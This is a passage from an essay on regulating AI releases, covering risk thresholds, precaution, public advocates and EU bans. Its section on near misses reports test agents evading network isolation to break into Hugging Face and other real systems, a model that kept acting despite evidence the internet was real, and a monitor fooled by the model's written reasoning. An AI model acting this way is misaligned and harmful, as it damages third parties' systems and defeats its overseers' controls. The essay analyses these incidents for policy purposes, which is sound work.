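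This would be easier to calculate than a probability of catastrophe, but it would not cap the total. The scores are relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models in the industry, so a model's score can fall because a rival has become more autonomous, even if the model is no safer. A budget would stop an authority from treating every application as if it were the first. But the authority could not work out the right total by weighing one application, so someone would have to choose it beforehand.

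### Who speaks for the people who are absent

The GDPR's balancing test relies on affected people being able to defend their own interests. TK went to court over the cameras, and a Facebook user can object to training, complain to an authority or get help from a consumer organisation. Someone who may be born in 2090 can do none of this. A farmer in Bolivia also has no part in an American court's decision on whether to block a model, even though extinction would kill the farmer too.

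One answer is that regulators already protect the public. The EDPB counts effects on society, and a consumer organisation brought the Cologne case for users who had not complained themselves. But that organisation relied on the rights of living consumers. An authority that has to decide a case also cannot argue the public's side as forcefully as the developer's lawyers argue theirs.

A public advocate, an office separate from the deciding authority, could fill part of this gap by arguing for people who cannot take part, much as a guardian speaks in court for a small child. It would need to know about a release in advance, pay its own experts and be able to appeal. It would also need the full test results, because with only the developer's summary it could do little more than ask whether the summary was true.

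American environmental law already includes some duties of this kind. According to Sunstein, the National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to discuss irreversible uses of resources, and courts insist that agencies do so before committing themselves. When agencies assess damage to nature, courts require them to count what people would pay to preserve places they will never visit. This brings some absent interests into the decision, but it measures how much living people value a place, and future people may need the place more than living people value it.

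The interests that an advocate for future people would defend are harder to identify. If humanity dies out, these people will never exist, and philosophers disagree about whether someone who never exists can lose anything. The legislature would have to settle this question when it created the office, because counting future people could raise the harm side of the balance from 8 billion lives to many trillions. The case for representing people alive in other countries does not depend on the answer, because they already exist and have the same interest in survival as everyone else. They are unrepresented only because they live outside the authority's territory.

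The people absent from the hearing also want different things. A cancer patient in Bolivia might gain more from an early release than any American investor, so an advocate who always argued for delay would misrepresent her. Those who would gain and those who bear only the risk could have separate advocates. This would make the hearing fairer, but nobody would have a veto, and a judge who had heard every side could still approve a release that turned out to be fatal.

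### What near misses can supply

Authorities estimate most risks from earlier cases, as the FDA did with natalizumab, but there can be no earlier cases of human extinction. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how aviation, healthcare and industry also collect reports of near misses, which help investigators find root causes. Some recent incidents in which AI models under test entered real outside systems could serve a similar purpose.

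In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. The agents should have been cut off from the internet, but they found a way around the controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to look for solutions to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says a team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how significant this was. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), an outside investigation found that about 700 agents had attacked the platform over six days, when people had thought only one or two were involved.

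OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 test runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations that its models had broken into, and neither had noticed the intrusion. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed.

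Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in these incidents, and it has since added tests for it. The incidents also exposed a weakness in one of its monitors. When Anthropic ran the monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it relied on the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. An authority that had counted the model's good behaviour and the monitor as two independent protections would have overestimated how safe they were together.

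Near misses are much less useful for estimating how likely a catastrophe is. The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those that Anthropic initially searched. This is the rate of break-ins during one kind of test, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. To turn it into a risk of catastrophe, an authority would need to know how often break-ins lead to one. An aviation regulator with records of 10,000 near misses and ten crashes can roughly estimate how often a near miss becomes a crash. An authority can't do the same for extinction because it has no past cases to count.

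Investigators can also disagree about what a near miss means. In July, Anthropic saw its incidents as closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models' behaviour, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 generally carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An authority that relied on the July explanation might have asked for better network settings and approved the model.

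A harmful act does not by itself prove that something is wrong with a model's aims. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that when researchers have looked closely at worrying behaviour, they have mostly found innocent explanations. Anthropic, however, looked more closely and found a more worrying explanation. A separate incident also suggests that the misconfiguration was not the whole problem. In a test described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

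METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, and that METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI.

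Better investigations would partly answer the argument about irreversibility, because authorities could learn from small failures before a large one. OpenAI and Anthropic both call their incidents warning shots and have strengthened their safeguards. But a dangerous model may not fail in small ways first. If it helped someone build a virus, the first visible failure could be a pandemic. Companies also have to discover their near misses in time. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and an authority weighing a release during that time would not have known about it.

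## Limits set before any weighing

A legislature may want to settle some questions before any developer applies for approval, because some wrong approvals can never be corrected. It can ban certain uses of AI, set a maximum level of risk, or require caution when nobody knows the probabilities.

### Bans that ignore benefits

The AI Act's first bans began to apply in February 2025, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). One of them forbids building facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet. To apply this ban, an authority only has to establish how a company collected the faces, regardless of how many crimes the database would help the police solve. Canada's privacy commissioners, by contrast, had to judge whether Clearview's purpose was appropriate before they could condemn its database.

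The newest ban covers "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans marketing AI systems intended to produce realistic intimate images, videos or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The same rules apply to AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, had supported the ban because existing law mainly dealt with the spread of such images rather than the tools that make them.

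Suppose a nudification app has two million paying customers and 500 women complain about it. In a balancing test, the provider could argue that two million people enjoy the app and that few of its victims suffer lasting harm. The ban makes both arguments irrelevant. In this respect it resembles the protection of the essence of a right, because no benefit can justify violating either.

General image generators are harder to judge because their providers do not intend them for this purpose. A provider breaks the law if its system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical changes. Under that standard, a provider may argue that a particular filter would be unreasonable for its system, but the safeguards it does adopt must match the state of the art and demonstrably work. It cannot make up for missing safeguards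 by showing that the generator is useful for other work, such as architecture.

Lawmakers weighed the interests before adopting the ban. In the preamble, they accept that it interferes with free expression and the freedom to conduct a business, and explain why they consider this proportionate. They limited the ban to realistic depictions and allowed for medical images of patients who cannot consent and for testers checking whether a system complies. Members of the European Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the Parliament's press release *AI Act*. The CJEU could still review the lawmakers' judgment, but an authority dealing with a particular app has no reason to weigh the interests again.

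A ban still needs someone to enforce it. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament warned in November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing it.

Bans work best when lawmakers can describe the harmful use in advance and society loses little by forbidding it. Almost anyone can recognise a fake nude, but it is much harder to recognise a model that could help start a pandemic, and the same model might help design vaccines. A law could forbid the release of "models that pose a catastrophic risk", but somebody would then have to decide how much risk is too much.

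### Britain's three bands of risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, sorted the risks from factories, mines and nuclear power stations into three bands in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It used one person's chance of being killed in a year as a guide.

| Band | Yearly risk of death | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits |
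| Tolerable | Between these limits and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a further precaution is reasonably practicable |

The top band is a risk threshold. The jobs a factory provides cannot justify exposing its neighbours to a 1 in 5,000 risk. However, HSE does allow such an activity to continue for "exceptional reasons", and it calls its figures guidelines rather than rigid limits. A law on AI would have to remove this exception or define it narrowly, because every developer of a powerful model would claim it.

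In the middle band, the employer has to compare the cost of each precaution with the risk it would remove. This test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal placed the burden of proof on the mine owner. Suppose a safety barrier costs £300,000 and would prevent injuries valued at £200,000. The barrier would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under the British test, the employer has to install it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A cost one and a half times the benefit probably isn't grossly disproportionate.

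No fixed ratio determines when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives the examples of spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees, which is grossly disproportionate, and spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people, which clearly is not. The greater the initial risk, the more the cost must exceed the benefit before an employer can refuse a safety measure. The test still weighs cost against benefit, but when the two are close, the employer must adopt the measure.

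Most regulation happens in this middle band. HSE says that the upper limits "rarely bite", because even dangerous industries stay well below them. In 1999/2000, about one in 13,000 workers in farming, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) died at work, compared with the limit of one in 1,000.

HSE also has a limit for accidents that kill many people at once. It proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. HSE adopted this limit because the public reacts differently to one disaster than to the same number of deaths spread over many small accidents, and a limit on each person's risk does not account for that difference.

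### What number to choose for AI

The numbers in existing AI laws measure computing power or the size of a disaster. They are not risk thresholds because they don't set a maximum probability. Developers mostly use capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that these are proxies for risk and don't specify how likely or severe the harm would be.

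*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives one developer 4% for how well it defines the risk it will tolerate. The developer promises to avoid "severe harm" but never defines it. The assessment recommends that companies state a maximum for each type of risk, ideally as a probability and a number of deaths or amount of damage. Other researchers, including Koessler and colleagues (2024), have developed guidance for tying capability thresholds to numerical tiers of risk. A company would then have to explain why the chance of an attack stays below a stated figure if a model passes its biology test.

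HSE's limits show how hard it is to choose that figure. Extinction would kill everyone, so a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of it exposes each person to a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death. That is at HSE's limit for the public, yet over a century it adds up to a 1% chance that humanity dies out. If HSE's limit for disasters falls in proportion to the number of deaths, it allows an accident that kills 500 people once in 50,000 years, and one that kills 8 billion once in 800 billion years. For extinction, that is 80 million times stricter than the limit for the public. HSE designed the disaster limit for industrial sites and warns that it may not suit other kinds of risk, so neither limit can simply be copied into a law on AI.

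Smaller disasters are closer to those HSE's limit was meant to cover. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Spread evenly, that is about 4% a year, or 200 times HSE's limit for a single site. The comparison is unfair to any one developer, because the forecast covers all AI and includes events that cause damage without killing anyone. But if 200 models shared the risk equally, each would be just within the limit, so a threshold for individual models would also need a limit on their combined risk.

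### Showing that a model is below the limit

Suppose a legislature caps a model's risk of causing a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 a year. Confirming directly, with 95% confidence, that a model meets this limit would take about 30,000 years of observation without a catastrophe. Observing 30,000 models for one year would be enough only if their risks were similar and independent.

A developer can instead break the catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each, as engineers do for nuclear reactors. For a biological attack, it might estimate a 1 in 10 chance that a capable group tries to use the model in a given year, a 1 in 10 chance that the safeguards fail, a 1 in 10 chance that the model supplies knowledge the group lacked, and a 1 in 100 chance that the attack becomes a pandemic. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit. But if each estimate is three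 times too low, the real risk is about 1 in 1,200, or about eight times the limit.

Tests can improve some of these estimates. Testers can measure how often the safeguards fail, and a trial with volunteers could show how much the model helps a novice with harmless laboratory tasks. But no trial can show how many terrorists will try. The steps may also depend on one another, because a group skilled enough to defeat the safeguards is probably better at growing a virus.

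If the law set a threshold for harm without a rule for handling uncertainty, the dispute would move from the benefits to the estimate of harm. The law would have to specify who makes the estimate, and whether the best guess or a cautious upper estimate counts. If developers make it, those that have spent billions training a model will tend to put the harm just below the limit.

### Precaution when nobody knows the probabilities

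The precautionary principle allows an authority to act before scientists have established that a danger is real. Janssen and van Asselt note that it has no single accepted definition. In the best-known version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

The leading EU case, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), case T-13/99, concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers mixed into animal feed to speed up growth. EU governments feared that resistant bacteria would develop in animals and spread to people, and that related medicines would stop working. They withdrew the antibiotic's authorisation in 1998, although their own scientific committee saw no immediate danger. The manufacturer challenged the withdrawal, but the EU's Court of First Instance upheld it.

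*Precautionary Principle*, a review of the court's case law, explains that the court did not require conclusive evidence that resistance would spread to people, but ruled out measures based on "mere conjecture". The governments needed a scientific assessment of how likely and how serious the harm was. They also had to decide what level of risk was unacceptable for society, and could not set that level at zero.

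The *Pfizer* standard would help with some of the problems of calculating catastrophic risk. A stranger who promises to save a trillion lives by magic offers only conjecture, so an authority could ignore him without multiplying the lives by the probability that he is telling the truth. A controlled study in which novices came much closer to making a virus with a model's help would be enough to act on, even if nobody knew how many people would misuse the model. Surveys in which AI researchers put the risk of extinction at 5% are harder to classify, because they record what informed people believe, but a court might want to know the evidence behind those beliefs.

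*Pfizer* permits precaution but doesn't settle how much is right. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued for a stricter rule, called maximin, in some cases. Under maximin, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Suppose a new model could find drugs that save 200,000 lives but might also help someone create a virus that kills a billion people, and nobody can estimate the probability of that happening. The worst outcome of releasing the model is a billion deaths. The worst outcome of withholding it is that 200,000 patients die without the drugs, so under maximin the authority should withhold the model.

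The rule gives the same answer however unlikely the virus is, and would do so even if the drugs could save 900 million people, so its defenders restrict it. The political philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous, thought it suitable only where people cannot rely on probabilities, care little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the other options. Sunstein reserves it for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, and he also considers the cost of avoiding them.

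AI meets these conditions only in part. Forecasters do give probabilities, but their estimates differ so much that an authority could reasonably distrust them all. The gains also matter a great deal to some people, such as those who will die of cancer without a cure. Maximin is more convincing when the choice is between releasing a model now and releasing it after another year of testing, because being cautious then means giving up much less.

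### Whether precaution forbids everything

Sunstein is also known for objecting to strong forms of the precautionary principle. Every option carries some risk, he argues, so a principle that forbids risky actions forbids every option, including doing nothing. Withdrawing an antibiotic from feed may leave more animals sick, and blocking a model may leave the world without a vaccine in the next natural pandemic. People who think the principle gives clear guidance have usually noticed only one of the dangers.

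This objection defeats a rule against all risk, but *Pfizer* never required one. An authority can apply the same standard of evidence to the dangers on both sides. If tests show that a model helps novices grow viruses, and the claim that blocking it will cause a disaster depends on a vaccine nobody has begun to design, precaution favours blocking the model. If researchers are already using the model to design a vaccine against a virus that is spreading, the evidence may favour release.

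Defenders of precaution can also require that a precaution not create a danger as grave as the one it prevents. Delaying one model by six months would rarely do so, since researchers still have all the earlier models. A permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI would be harder to defend, because it might leave humanity unable to stop some other catastrophe. The authority could not then use maximin to choose, because extinction is the worst outcome either way. It would have to compare probabilities after all, or look for a precaution that reduces one danger without increasing the other.

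### A limit first, then proportionality

A release procedure could combine these methods. The legislature would set a maximum risk of catastrophe for each model, and developers could not release a model that exceeded it, whatever its benefits. A model below the limit would go on to the proportionality questions about benefit, safer alternatives and harm to individuals. A health chatbot would normally pass the first stage quickly, and its approval would depend on the second.

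Suppose the limit is a 1 in a million yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people. A model for medical research would save 50,000 lives a year, but its developer's cautious estimate of the risk is 1 in 100,000. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year. The model would pass a cost-benefit test because it would save a net 40,000 lives a year, but the limit forbids it because the risk is ten times the maximum allowed.

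The developer then removes the model's knowledge of dangerous viruses. The new version saves only 35,000 lives a year, but its risk is 1 in 2 million, which lowers the expected toll to 500. This version passes and saves a net 34,500 lives. If the estimates are right, the limit reduces the net number of lives saved by 5,500 a year, which is a serious objection to it. But if both versions are twice as dangerous as the developer thinks, the first saves a net 30,000 lives and the second 34,000, so the safer version is better even by the cost-benefit calculation. Estimates of this kind could easily be wrong by much more than a factor of two.

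The remaining 1 in 2 million risk should still count at the second stage. HSE expects risks below its upper limit to be reduced further, and an authority could do the same by applying the gross disproportion test to further safeguards. If €10 million of extra security halved the remaining risk, it would prevent 250 expected deaths a year, and the developer could hardly call the cost grossly disproportionate. Without this step, developers would have no reason to make a model safer once its risk was just below the limit.

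European law already has a similar structure. In *Pfizer*, the governments had to decide which level of risk was unacceptable, and the court then examined whether withdrawing the antibiotic was proportionate. The court was checking a restriction on a company, whereas the combined procedure would also apply the proportionality test to the company's release.

### Whether the limit is just another balance

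Critics can object that setting the limit itself requires balancing benefits against harms. A limit of zero would stop all advanced AI, and any higher limit accepts some chance of catastrophe in return for some benefit. If people cannot weigh extinction against medical progress for one model, it is hard to see how they could do it for all models at once.

HSE's own account supports this objection. HSE says its boundaries come from "deliberation and negotiation" and reflect what the people involved value. The limit for accidents with 50 deaths goes back to a study of the oil and chemical plants on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. After improvements to the plants, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable, and that judgment became the basis for a general limit. They were deciding about plants that already existed, with jobs and fuel supplies at stake. Such a limit may reflect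 what people had become used to more than what they ought to accept.

Setting a threshold does require balancing, as the objection holds, but when and where the balancing happens can still matter. An authority that decides about a finished model knows which company will lose money, which patients are waiting and how much harm each week of delay causes. Lawmakers who set a limit three years earlier know much less about who will gain from it, so it is harder for them to choose a number to suit one company. They can also consider the total risk from all expected models.

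Setting the limit in public also lets people who will never take part in a release decision argue about the limit. HSE first published its tolerability limits for nuclear power in 1988, after Sir Frank Layfield, who had led a public inquiry into a new reactor, recommended it. HSE thought that the many people who were already worried deserved an accurate account of the dangers, and it disagreed with those who thought that discussing such risks would only provoke needless objections.

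Companies will still lobby over the limit, and lawmakers may give in. New York's legislature passed a prohibition on unreasonably dangerous releases in 2025 and removed it before it took effect. Lawmakers may also choose a limit so high that it never stops anything, or one that new evidence soon makes obsolete. Reviewing the limit at fixed intervals could help keep it current. Any change should cover only later applications, so that developers could not renegotiate the limit for a model already awaiting approval.

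A legislature can raise the risk limit when a valuable model exceeds it, but its members would have to vote publicly for a higher risk of catastrophe. A company that sets its own limit can relax it by revising a policy, as Anthropic did when it gave up its general commitment to stop unilaterally.
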